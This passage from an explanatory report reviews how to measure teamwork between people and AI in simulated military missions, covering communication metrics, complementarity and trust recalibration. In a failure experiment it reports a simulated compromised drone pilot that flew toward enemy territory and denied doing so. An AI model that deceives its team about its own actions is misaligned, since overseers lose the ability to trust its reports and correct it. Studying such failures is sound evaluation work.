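If the three members each send a third of the messages, the entropy is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three senders. It is 0.92 bits if the navigator sends 80% and the others send 10% each, and 0 if one member sends everything. An evaluator can repeat the calculation for successive stretches of the mission to see when messages become more or less evenly divided among the team.

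This calculation ignores the order of events. Recurrence analysis takes order into account by looking for sequences that a team repeats. Demir and colleagues apply it in these steps:

1. Divide the mission into minutes and record, for each member, whether they sent a message in that minute.
2. Compare every minute with every later one. A recurrence is a pair of minutes in which the same members sent messages and the same members did not.
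3. Look for recurrences that follow one another. If minutes 1, 2 and 3 match minutes 4, 5 and 6, the team has repeated a three-minute sequence. On a grid of all the pairs, these matches form a diagonal line.
4. Divide the number of recurrences on such lines by the number of all recurrences. The result is called determinism.

Two invented six-minute logs show the difference. A minute is marked A if only the navigator writes, B if only the pilot writes, and C if only the photographer writes.

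| Log | Entropy | Recurrences | In a repeated sequence | Determinism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C A B C | 1.58 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| A B C C B A | 1.58 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Both teams have the same mix of senders, but only the first repeats a sequence in the same order.

*Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* (2019) reports that teams performed best when determinism was neither very high nor very low. Coordination in these teams was "metastable", meaning that they had regular patterns but could leave them when the situation changed. Very high determinism may mean that a team is rigid and will keep to its routine when a new target requires something else, while very low determinism may mean that the members have no routine and can't predict what the others will do.

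The good middle range is hard to locate. Demir and colleagues give examples of a rigid team at 52%, a metastable one at 47% and an unstable one at 34%. But their example of a less predictable all-human team, from the experiment on beliefs, scored 46%, almost the same as the metastable team. These scores are from single teams, not averages, so they can't establish a cut-off.

Determinism also depends on how researchers code the log. For the experiment on beliefs, Cooke and colleagues analysed the sequence of senders and receivers and found no significant difference in determinism between the two groups. Demir and colleagues recorded whether each member wrote in each minute and reported that teams who believed their pilot was synthetic were more stable.

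Silence can also raise determinism. In the rigid example team, high determinism tended to coincide with periods when nobody wrote anything. An evaluator who saw only the percentage might think the team was repeating a routine when its members had stopped communicating.

### Synthetic, novice and expert pilots

Cooke and colleagues used the drone simulation to compare three kinds of pilot, with ten teams for each. The first was a synthetic pilot, a computer model of human thinking and memory that could read and write simple English. The second was an inexperienced participant, and the third was an experimenter who followed a script for sending and requesting information at the right time. Each team flew five missions.

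| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, fifth mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

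Teams with an expert pilot did best on every measure of performance. Teams with a synthetic pilot processed targets less efficiently than teams with a novice, but the difference in their mission scores was not statistically significant. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, conclude that synthetic teams performed as well as novice teams at the mission level. But with only ten teams of each kind, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two performed equally well.

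The synthetic teams' mission scores may also overstate how well the software performs. In four of their 50 missions, technical problems kept the synthetic pilot from interacting with its teammates. Cooke and colleagues treated these scores as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates. This is reasonable for estimating how well the teams do when the software works, but someone deciding whether to use it would want to count the failures.

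The results for pushing and pulling are harder to interpret. Cooke and colleagues conclude that synthetic teams pulled more than they pushed, because they sent few status updates, repeated more requests and did not ask fewer questions over time. But these teams asked the fewest questions of all. Demir and colleagues likewise write that all-human teams pushed and pulled more, although their summary table lists synthetic teams as pulling more than they pushed.

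The published counts allow a rough check. Averaging the questions in the first and fifth missions and adding repeated requests gives about 2.3 status updates per request for synthetic teams, 1.7 for novice teams and 1.6 for expert teams. This isn't the full anticipation ratio, because it leaves out suggestions and plans. On these figures, the best teams had the lowest ratio, probably in part because the expert followed a script that included asking questions. The expert teams stood out because they exchanged more status updates and requests, and did so in time.

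The instructions may explain some of the difference in status updates. Because the synthetic pilot had trouble with ordinary English, Cooke and colleagues gave its teammates example sentences and advised them to put everything about a waypoint in one message. A navigator who follows this advice sends the same information in fewer messages.

All of these results come from software that predates today's language models. They are still useful for understanding the measures, but they are poor evidence of how a current AI would communicate.

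### Predicting performance from what teams say

If communication reveals how well a team is working, an evaluator should be able to spot a struggling team before the mission ends. Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath (2025) tested this in *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue*, using transcripts of 222 missions in the game Minecraft. Each three-person team had a medic, an engineer who cleared obstacles, and a transporter who moved victims. Some teams also had an AI adviser, but the researchers did not use the advisers' data.

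The researchers used software to find 12 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. One topic contained "green", "blue", "hallway", "victims" and "red". They then sorted the transcripts into eight clusters based on how much of each transcript belonged to each topic. A mission's cluster was significantly related to its score.

In *TRIBE*, a follow-up that uses the same data, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) report that the method identified the mission's cluster with 47% accuracy from the first tenth of a transcript and 76% accuracy from the first third. Always guessing the most common cluster would have been right 15.8% of the time.

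These percentages measure how often part of a transcript falls into the same cluster as the whole, not how accurately the clusters predict performance. Some agreement is guaranteed because the whole includes the part. The clusters explained 18.5% of the variation in scores, or 25.4% after the researchers improved the method, so knowing a team's cluster helps predict its score but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

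Practice probably accounts for part of the relationship. Each team played two missions in the same game, and people usually do better the second time. The four clusters with the highest average scores consisted mostly of second missions, and the next three mostly of first missions. An evaluator can predict that a team's first mission will score lower without reading a transcript. Practice is less likely to explain the lowest-scoring cluster, which contained almost equal numbers of first and second missions.

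Several features besides topics were related to performance. Teams scored higher if they put in more effort, spoke more words in total and had members who were good at reading other people's feelings. They scored lower if their members were prone to anger. The worst cluster had long periods of inaction, an uneven division of work and unbalanced communication. A team that finds more victims also has more to talk about, so the link with total words doesn't show that talking more helps.

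The follow-up found that communication changed differently over time in teams with AI advisers than in teams with no adviser, while teams with a human adviser showed no significant difference. Teams without an adviser were also more often in high-scoring clusters, which Jalal-Kamali and colleagues attribute to stronger teams having been assigned to that group. But they identified the stronger teams from transcripts recorded during the missions, when advisers could already have affected what people said, so they can't rule out that the advice made communication worse.

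The method worked better in a bomb-disposal game, where clusters explained 44.3% of the variation in scores. Teams in that game could talk only while planning, so their transcripts contained more discussion of strategy. A measure that predicts performance well in one exercise may do much worse in another.

### Language models as teammates

People can write to a language model in ordinary English, which removes one of the main limitations of the synthetic pilot but also changes what the measures mean. In human teams, a falling number of messages is often a good sign, because people who know each other's habits need fewer words. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that a drop in messages is not always a good sign when a teammate is an AI.

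In that study, a human or AI helper guided a worker in reproducing a target arrangement. When the two could not see the same view, the AI helper sent less as the trials went on, apparently because it didn't ask for clarification rather than because it had become more efficient. The paper calls this drop statistically significant, but the reported test result, F(1, 28) = 3.91, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the drop is uncertain.

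Language models also distribute information over time differently than people do. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) compared people and language models who instructed an AI to recreate a layout. People described the layout in stages, while most of the models described nearly all of it in their first message. Counting messages would suggest that the people communicated more, even if both had conveyed the same facts. The teams with people produced less accurate layouts, mainly because they got the proportions of individual elements wrong. This may be because proportions are hard to describe, so it doesn't show that communicating in stages is worse.

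Few studies seem to calculate the anticipation ratio or determinism for people working with language models. The available evidence suggests that evaluators can calculate both measures but shouldn't interpret them by the standards of human teams. For example, a model that sends everything at once and then waits will produce long silences, which could raise determinism even if the team is coordinating well.

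### Why more communication may not help

A fluent AI can easily produce any number of clear, polite messages, but research on teams of AIs shows that these may achieve little. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams of the strongest model wrote 3.4 times as much text to one another as teams of the weakest. Yet communication did not improve the strongest teams' results beyond chance variation, and the weakest teams did worse. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that received the outcome of each agent's work anyway. All of these reports would count as pushes by Johnson and colleagues' definition.

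*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) found that communication improved cooperation both in groups of people and in groups of language models. The models improved more but still cooperated less well than people. Whether a message helps probably depends on whether it contains something the recipient needs and doesn't already have.

Asking another AI to judge the quality of communication may not solve the problem. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues gave a language model, Llama 3.3, information about the search-and-rescue task and asked it to label the eight clusters by behaviour and performance. It labelled the worst cluster "Good Communication". They tested only this model, which is no longer among the strongest, and acknowledge that better ones might succeed.

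A more reliable approach is to trace particular facts through the team. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements: the message format must be able to carry the necessary information, the sender must choose the relevant facts, and the recipient must use them correctly. Suppose the photographer in the drone simulation needs the pilot to stay above 3,000 feet. An evaluator can check whether the chat system allows the photographer to say so, whether the photographer did so before the drone reached the target, and whether the pilot then flew high enough. The number of messages and their friendliness don't count toward passing this test.

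The same approach can show whether fluency makes people accept an AI's messages too readily. In the experiment with medical questions, word-by-word uncertainty scores raised acceptance without clearly raising accuracy. An evaluator could test fluency by giving two groups an AI teammate that sends the same facts and errors at the same times, but writes polished prose for one group and terse notes for the other. If the first group accepts more of the errors, the polished prose has made the AI more persuasive without adding information.

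## Measuring joint decisions

A team can pass every fact to the right person in time and still choose the wrong target. An evaluator also has to examine the team's joint decisions to find out whether it chooses well. A decision is joint if both a person and the AI contribute to it before the team commits.

This rules out some decisions that look joint in a log. If a pilot attacks a contact without having looked at her tablet, she decided alone, even though a recommendation was on the screen. If a drone announces an attack and carries it out before she can read the message, the drone decided alone.

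### Four ways to share a decision

What an evaluator needs to log depends on how the person and the AI divide the decision.

| Arrangement | Who commits the team | Events to log |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends and a person decides | The person | What the AI recommended and when, whether she opened it, her own first choice if she made one, her final choice |
| A person delegates | The AI, within limits she sets | What she handed over, the limits, what she knew about the AI at that moment, what it chose, when she took control back |
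| Both propose and negotiate | Both, by agreeing | Every proposal, objection and revision in order, with its source, and the final plan |
| The AI acts unless vetoed | The AI, by default | When it announced the action, how long she had to stop it, whether she looked, whether she vetoed it |

An AI that recommends options can influence the decision by what it leaves out. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force's DASH experiments on AI-assisted planning, distinguishes between two human roles. A human "in the loop" helps to work out the decision, while a human "on the loop" makes the final choice from options that the computer has already sorted and prioritised. (Other people use "on the loop" for someone who supervises a system and can stop it.) If the computer sorts the options, the evaluator should also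 log the ones it discarded, since the best one may be among them.

A person who delegates makes her choice earlier, when she decides whether to hand over the task. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) distinguishes delegation from "judgment integration", in which both members assess the case and someone has to combine the two assessments. A pilot who delegates never assesses the contacts, so the evaluator can only judge whether she was right to hand over that task, with those limits, given what she knew.

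A record of accepted and rejected outputs doesn't capture negotiation. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team may choose an option that neither member first proposed. Suppose a pilot proposes a northern route, the AI proposes a southern one, and they settle on the northern route after a ten-minute wait. An evaluator who logged only the first proposals and the final route would conclude that the AI had contributed nothing.

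When a person doesn't veto a machine's action, it is hard to tell why. In *Employing Manned and Autonomous Machines*, Cooley and Oswalt (2024) give the example of a car that warns of a collision and then brakes or steers by itself, while the driver can override it. They treat letting the car act as the highest of three levels of trust, but a driver who does nothing may have agreed, missed the alarm or had no time to react. They suggest tracking the driver's eyes or head, which would at least show whether the driver looked.

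### Performance and effectiveness

Military evaluators commonly use measures of performance to describe how well a team carries out its tasks, such as the share of contacts it classifies correctly or the minutes it takes. They use separate measures of effectiveness to describe whether the mission achieved its purpose. For example, if the purpose of the F-16 exercise is to let other aircraft pass safely, the measure would be how many get through.

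Performance can improve while effectiveness stays the same. If the other aircraft arrive at a fixed hour, classifying contacts in half the time does not help them. A team that classifies four of five contacts correctly may still fail completely if the fifth is the missile battery on the aircraft's route.

Effectiveness matters more to a commander, but it can be measured only once per mission, while performance can be measured at every contact. The effectiveness result also depends partly on luck and on the enemy. An evaluator therefore usually needs both measures, and should work out before the exercise how performance is supposed to lead to effectiveness.

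### Comparing the team with its better member

Complementarity means that the team does better than either member would alone:

Complementarity = team's score − the higher of the person's score alone and the AI's score alone

In the earlier jamming example, the team got 33 contacts right and its better member got 30, so its complementarity was 3 contacts.

An evaluator needs all three conditions to calculate this. Here are two invented exercises:

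| | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Gain over the person | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exercise | 70 | 65 | 78 | +8 | +8 |
| Second exercise | 70 | 85 | 78 | +8 | −7 |

In the second exercise, the team would have done better by letting the AI decide everything. Without the AI-alone condition, the exercises would look equally successful.

If an AI only gives advice, the evaluator can calculate the AI's solo score by assuming that the team always took its first recommendation. The person alone, the AI alone and the team all need the same missions, time limits and scoring. Each also needs enough runs, because the higher of two noisy averages tends to overstate the better member's true score. If the person and the AI both truly score 70 and each measured average has a standard error of 3, the higher one will be about 71.7 on average. A team that also scores 70 will then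 seem 1.7 points worse than its better member.

Campagner and colleagues use the eight patterns of right and wrong decisions described earlier to work out when complementarity is possible. If the team always keeps an answer that both members gave, only their disagreements matter. The team beats the AI if it corrects more of the AI's errors than it discards of the AI's right answers, and the same condition applies to beating the person.

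Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no decisions. The person and the AI are both right on 55, only the person is right on 15, only the AI is right on 25, and both are wrong on 5. Alone, the person gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. If the team sides with the person on 12 of the 15 decisions only she got right, and with the AI on 22 of the 25 only it got right, the team gets 55 + 12 + 22 = 89 right. The team has corrected 12 of the AI's errors and rejected 3 of the AI's right answers, so the team's complementarity is 12 − 3 = 9.

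Now suppose the person and the AI are as accurate as before, but she is wrong on every case the AI gets wrong. The team can't correct any of the AI's errors, so it can score at most 80. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) likewise includes the correlation between human and machine errors in its model. It also cites Hemmer and colleagues, who had earlier identified differences in information and ability as the sources of complementarity.

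In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting an AI that is much more accurate than they are. Even people who stay alert have little to add when the AI is much better than they are, as in the study of fake hotel reviews.

### What the experiments have found

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 370 results comparing people, AI systems and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

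*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Working as a team hurt performance when making decisions but improved it when creating content. When people were better than the AI, the team usually beat both, but when the AI was better, the team usually did worse than the AI alone. The studies from 2022 and 2023 found no overall effect, which might have suggested that the problem was going away.

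Newer evidence does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than their better member alone (g = −0.35). If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.35 means the team scores 3.5 points lower than its better member.

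The shortfall rests on much less data than the gain. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular team. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

Teams did better, compared with both people alone and the better of the two members alone, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This would make sense if each handled the part they were better at. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a hypothesis to test in experiments.

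AI agents also did nearly all of the new meta-analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. A second AI from another company agreed with 90% of the decisions on which abstracts to keep and found no errors in the numbers extracted from 30 papers. The researchers checked only a small part of the work themselves, and they acknowledge that different models may make similar errors.

For simulated missions, the larger problem is that the meta-analysis excludes experiments with rule-based aids or "Wizard-of-Oz" setups, in which a person plays the AI. Researchers often use both in simulators.

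Individual teams can achieve complementarity. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with help from a language model. The teams scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the two benchmarks, a gain of about 10%. Both the person "alone" and the AI had recommendations from a conventional algorithm. This is a fair comparison if a real manager would have that algorithm anyway. The result is very unlikely to depend on which people took part, but it covers only three sequences of demand and deliveries.

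### Whether the team understands the situation

Measuring how a team reaches a decision helps to show whether it chose well because it understood the situation or because it was lucky. Cooley and Oswalt adopt a distinction between "taskwork", the work that completes the mission, and "teamwork", the thoughts, feelings and behaviour that let members work together.

Evaluators often test situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley developed a widely used method in which the evaluator freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions whose answers can be checked against the simulator's data, such as where the third drone is, which contacts can reach it and whether it will have enough fuel to return. The score is the share of correct answers. Freezing interrupts the mission, so some evaluators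 instead ask one question at a time while it continues and record how long the answer takes. However, a pilot who is aware of the situation may still answer slowly because she is busy.

To measure shared understanding, the evaluator asks several members the same questions and compares their answers. Agreement and accuracy need separate scores because members who share a wrong answer will act on it together. If a pilot and her wingman give the same answer to nine out of ten questions, and six of those nine answers are right, they agree on 90% of the questions but are both right on only 60%, and they share a wrong answer on the other 30%.

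Cooley and Oswalt's questions cover five areas taken from research on human teams: equipment, execution, interaction, composition and time. For example, a pilot and a drone might need the same information about what the drone's sensor can detect, how they will carry out the attack, who reports to whom, what each of them does well and which task is most urgent.

It's less obvious what "shared" means when one member is software. The evaluator can compare the pilot's answers with the positions, plan and objective the drone had stored at the moment of the freeze. This doesn't require her to decide whether the drone understands anything. She can also ask the pilot what the drone will do next and see whether it does that. If the drone predicts the pilot's actions, she can check those predictions the same way.

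An evaluator can ask a language model the questions in words, but its answers may not match the information that determines its next action. If the model answers that a valley is defended and then plans a route through it, the pilot and the model don't share an understanding that is useful for the mission. The evaluator should therefore check the model's answers against its actions.

A team gains from members who know different things, so their knowledge need not overlap completely. The evaluator should list beforehand which facts both members need, such as a change of objective. Otherwise a pilot who memorises every sensor reading will raise the team's score while neglecting her own job.

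### The DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force began a series of exercises called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each of the first three focused on one step in battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons. Software teams built AI tools for that step, and battle managers tried them in a simulation in Las Vegas.

In the DASH 2 wargame in July 2025, battle managers chose weapons for targets. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), when an order arrived, the tool ranked the available weapons by preference, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose one. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity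 and quality. Crews with the tools and crews without them are two of the three conditions for measuring complementarity.

The published figures, though, mostly describe the tools' output. Two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 solutions per problem. With three minutes per problem, a crew that looked at every solution would have about 0.6 seconds for each. The crew therefore has to rely on the tool's ranking, and the quality of the ranking matters far more than the number of solutions.

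The reported figures for speed and number of options also differ. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times as fast as people and produced thirty times as many solutions. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude recalls that the machines took eight seconds and produced ten options, while people took 16 minutes and produced three. That would make the machines 120 times as fast. Ohlund and Claude may have counted different things. Claude added that some of the options were not viable. For example, a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

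In DASH 3, held in September 2025, the tools produced whole plans, or "courses of action", for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. DVIDS, the US military's media service, published the results that received the most attention.

| | People | AI tools | People choosing with the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viable and tactically valid plans | 48% | 97% (best tool) | not reported |
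| Time to produce them | about 19 minutes | under a minute | not reported |

These figures compare people's plans with machines' plans, and even that comparison is tilted towards the machines. It sets the best tool's 97% against 48% for people in general. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund explains that the organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text so that its software could use them.

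The tools' advantage is still real, since crews in a war will also face unfamiliar problems under stress. But it doesn't measure how well a crew chooses when it has a tool. A crew that picked at random from the best tool's plans would choose a viable one 97% of the time, so even a perfect crew could improve on that by only three percentage points. Crews could add much more by choosing the best of several viable plans, but measuring this requires a score for how good each plan is.

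Crews also change the AI's plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told DVIDS that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Her changes might have improved those plans or made them worse. An evaluator could find out by having expert judges compare the AI's first plan, the crew's final plan with the tool, and a plan by an unaided crew, without telling them which is which.

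The Air Force's 2026 exercises came closer to testing whole decisions. In May, the MASH exercise linked three tools that worked out the possible actions against a target, matched weapons to those actions and produced plans. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and completed five or six with the tool. The lead researcher reported more and better plans in the second week. By then the developers had improved the tools and the crews had a week's practice, and the report doesn't separate the two effects. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the analysis was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions.

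ExecutiveGov reported on a later DASH exercise in September 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools. Software measured how the crews carried out each process and showed the results immediately, while researchers studied the crews' mental workload. Henley gives no figures and mentions no runs with the AI alone. Immediate results help developers, but they may also lead everyone to improve what the screen displays, such as speed, at the expense of choices that are harder to score.

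### Decisions with no agreed right answer

Ohlund wants future exercises to include problems with "no perfect answer". Evaluators can't count correct decisions on these problems, so they may be tempted to measure whether people are willing to let the AI decide.

DARPA's In the Moment programme studies that willingness. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a British trial that used the programme's methods in October 2025. (Dstl is the UK's defence research laboratory.) Medics had to decide whom to treat first after simulated incidents with many casualties. The researchers first used scenarios on a computer and then in virtual reality to measure how much weight each medic gave to four things:

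- merit, such as whether to treat an attacker or a victim first
- the quality of life a patient could expect
- the length of life a patient could expect
- affiliation, such as whether to favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable

An AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed the medic's responses and decided whether they trusted it enough to delegate to it. The researchers told participants only afterwards that the medic was an AI. The Dstl account does not include results.

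Hiding the AI prevented participants' opinions of AI in general from affecting their choices. But it also meant that the trial measured willingness to delegate to what seemed to be a human medic. People might respond differently to the same decisions if they knew software had made them.

Even if medics delegate more readily to an aligned decision-maker, that won't show the decisions were good. A medic who gives too little weight to a patient's chances of survival will find nothing wrong with a decision-maker that does the same. As with overlapping errors, the decision-maker most like her is the least likely to correct her mistakes.

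Some priorities may be unacceptable even if many medics hold them. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, and it forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality. An AI that learned to favour its own side's wounded would match some medics' preferences but break these rules. Dstl suggests that more confidence in delegating could save lives by letting medics treat larger groups faster, but this depends on how good the delegated decisions are.

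Evaluators can score part of a decision even when experts disagree about the best answer. Experts will usually agree that some answers are wrong, such as treating a sprained wrist before a severed artery. Evaluators can also check whether the team used the information it had and followed priorities that the medical service had approved in advance.

A trial could test directly whether alignment misleads people by varying alignment and medical skill separately. Some medics would meet an aligned decision-maker that makes clinical errors, and others a misaligned one that makes none. If medics were still more willing to delegate to the first, their willingness would measure similarity, and their patients would be worse off.

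## Measuring how trust and teamwork adjust when the mission changes

A medic or pilot who has learned how far to trust a decision-maker may need to reassess that trust when conditions change, for example when the AI develops a fault, an unfamiliar kind of target appears, or headquarters sends new orders. An evaluator then needs to know how quickly people notice the change and whether they adjust correctly.

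### Three kinds of change

Suppose a pilot's drones identify 90% of contacts correctly, and something changes halfway through the mission.

| Change | Example | What the pilot should do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gets worse | A software fault lowers the drones' accuracy to 70% for every contact | Trust all identifications less |
| The task moves outside what the AI is good at | Half of the contacts are now boats. The drones identify 50% of boats correctly and still identify 90% of everything else | Trust identifications of boats less and the rest as before |
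| The objective changes | The pilot's new orders are to bring all four drones home instead of destroying as many targets as possible. The drones are still 90% accurate | Trust identifications as before, but stop following advice about what to attack |

The drones' overall accuracy falls to 70% whether the cause is the software fault or the boats. A pilot who lowers her estimate to 70% for every contact is right if the software is faulty. If boats are the problem, she trusts the drones 20 points too much on boats and 20 points too little on everything else.

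When the objective changes, the evaluator should ask the pilot about identifications and plans separately and count how often she follows advice that serves the old orders.

An exercise has to vary these changes separately. If the software fails just as new orders arrive and the pilot stops following the drones, the evaluator can't tell whether she noticed the fault, understood the orders or was too busy. The evaluator also needs some missions in which nothing changes, because trust can drift as people gain practice or get tired.

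### Recalibration time

Two quantities describe how well a person adjusts. The first is the success rate she expects from the AI minus its true success rate at that moment. The second, recalibration time, is how long after a change this gap takes to shrink to within a tolerance the evaluator chose beforehand, such as 10 percentage points, and stay there.

Suppose an AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% just after minute 10, and an operator estimates it every two minutes.

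| Minute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy (%) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Her estimate (%) | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 52 |
| Gap (points) | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

Her first estimate after the change differs from the AI's accuracy by 30 points, and the gap doesn't shrink to 10 points until minute 16, six minutes after the change. She still looks well calibrated over the whole mission, because her estimates average 76% and the AI's accuracy averages 72%.

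The averages look good partly because her early underestimates cancel some of her later overestimates. If we ignore the signs, the average gap is almost 10 points instead of 4. *Learning to Trust* (2026) uses a measure of this kind. It groups trials by the AI's displayed confidence and compares how often the AI was right in each group with how often people believed it was. It then averages the absolute differences, giving more weight to groups with more trials. People's errors on this measure shrank over the experiment, even when the AI's displayed confidence was systematically distorted or inverted. But this average also doesn't show when in a mission the errors occurred.

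Whether six minutes is slow depends on how much the operator could have learned in that time. Suppose she sees one result every two minutes, and the three results after the change are wrong, right and wrong. A wrong result is 5 times as likely at 50% accuracy as at 90% (0.5 ÷ 0.1), and a right result is 1.8 times as likely at 90% as at 50% (0.9 ÷ 0.5). Together, the three results are about 14 times as likely if the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50% as if it is still 90% (5 × 5 ÷ 1.8).

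If she had thought there was a one-in-ten chance of such a fall, the odds that it has happened are now about 1.5 to 1, and the best estimate she could make of the AI's accuracy is about 66%. Her own estimate at minute 16 was 60%, which is lower, so she wasn't slow to adjust, though she would have been if she had seen a result every 30 seconds. Evaluators should report how many results a person saw before recalibrating, as well as how many minutes it took.

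An operator's estimates alone don't show whether her behaviour changed. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three ways in which recalibration can fail: the person's reported belief doesn't change, it changes in the right direction but by too little, or it changes while her reliance stays the same. An operator who lowers her estimate to 60% but still accepts every score has failed in the third way. She needs practice at acting on her doubts, while someone whose estimate never changed needs better information. The paper also notes that people may answer carelessly when an experimenter keeps asking for the same judgement, so a flat series of estimates might only reflect boredom.

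### Failures in the aircraft simulation

*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on how teams cope with three types of failure in the drone simulation, which has a pilot, a navigator and a photographer. An experimenter posed as a synthetic pilot with a limited vocabulary. Twenty-two teams, each with two participants, flew ten missions in two sessions a week or two apart.

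| Failure | What happened | How the team could recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | A display stopped showing information such as the distance to the target | Pass on the missing information in time to take a good photo | 65% |
| Autonomy | The pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the team needed | Keep sending the correct information until the pilot acted on it | 64% |
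| Cyberattack | The pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied doing so | Report it to an intelligence officer by chat | 41% |

The low rate for the cyberattack is worrying because the experimenters had shown the navigators in training exactly which waypoint to avoid. But the attack happened only once, in the last ten minutes of the tenth mission. According to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, that mission had a higher workload than the others. The teams may have missed the attack because the pilot deceived them, or because they were busy and tired.

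Of the three types, only an autonomy failure clearly involves the AI getting worse. In an automation failure, the pilot is as capable as before but someone lacks information, so people have no reason to trust the pilot less. In the cyberattack, the pilot serves an enemy's objective. The team's own objective stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how teams respond to new orders.

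McNeese and colleagues report that average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second, on a five-point scale. They describe the scale inconsistently, with 5 meaning "strongly disagree" in the methods and "strongly agree" in the results. Their conclusions hold only if the results section is right, since otherwise trust rose. They also call the fall significant, but the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold.

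Even if trust did fall, the failures may not have caused the drop. Every team experienced failures, so there was no team without them for comparison. The researchers first measured trust after the fourth mission, when the teams had already been through several failures. The scores also can't show whether people lost trust in the pilot only after its own mistakes or also after display failures.

*Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) looked at what distinguished the teams that recovered. Its participants match the earlier paper's in number, age and sex, so these are almost certainly the same teams. Trust in the pilot explained 12% of the variation in recovery from autonomy failures but was not related to recovery from automation failures. This makes sense, because recovering from a lost display doesn't depend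 on how the team regards the pilot.

Communication patterns explained more of the variation, 28% for autonomy failures and 11% for automation failures. Teams that repeated longer sequences of messaging and silence recovered from more autonomy failures but fewer automation failures. This may be because a confused pilot needs the same information repeatedly, while people who lose a display have to ask someone they don't usually ask.

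Demir and colleagues' two example teams show the opposite. One, whose longest repeated sequence was four minutes, recovered from every failure, while the other, with a six-minute sequence, recovered only from the automation failure. Two teams can't overturn a statistical trend, but this trend is uncertain because it comes from only 22 teams, the analysis treats repeated measurements of the same teams as independent, and the researchers chose which predictors to keep with an automatic procedure.

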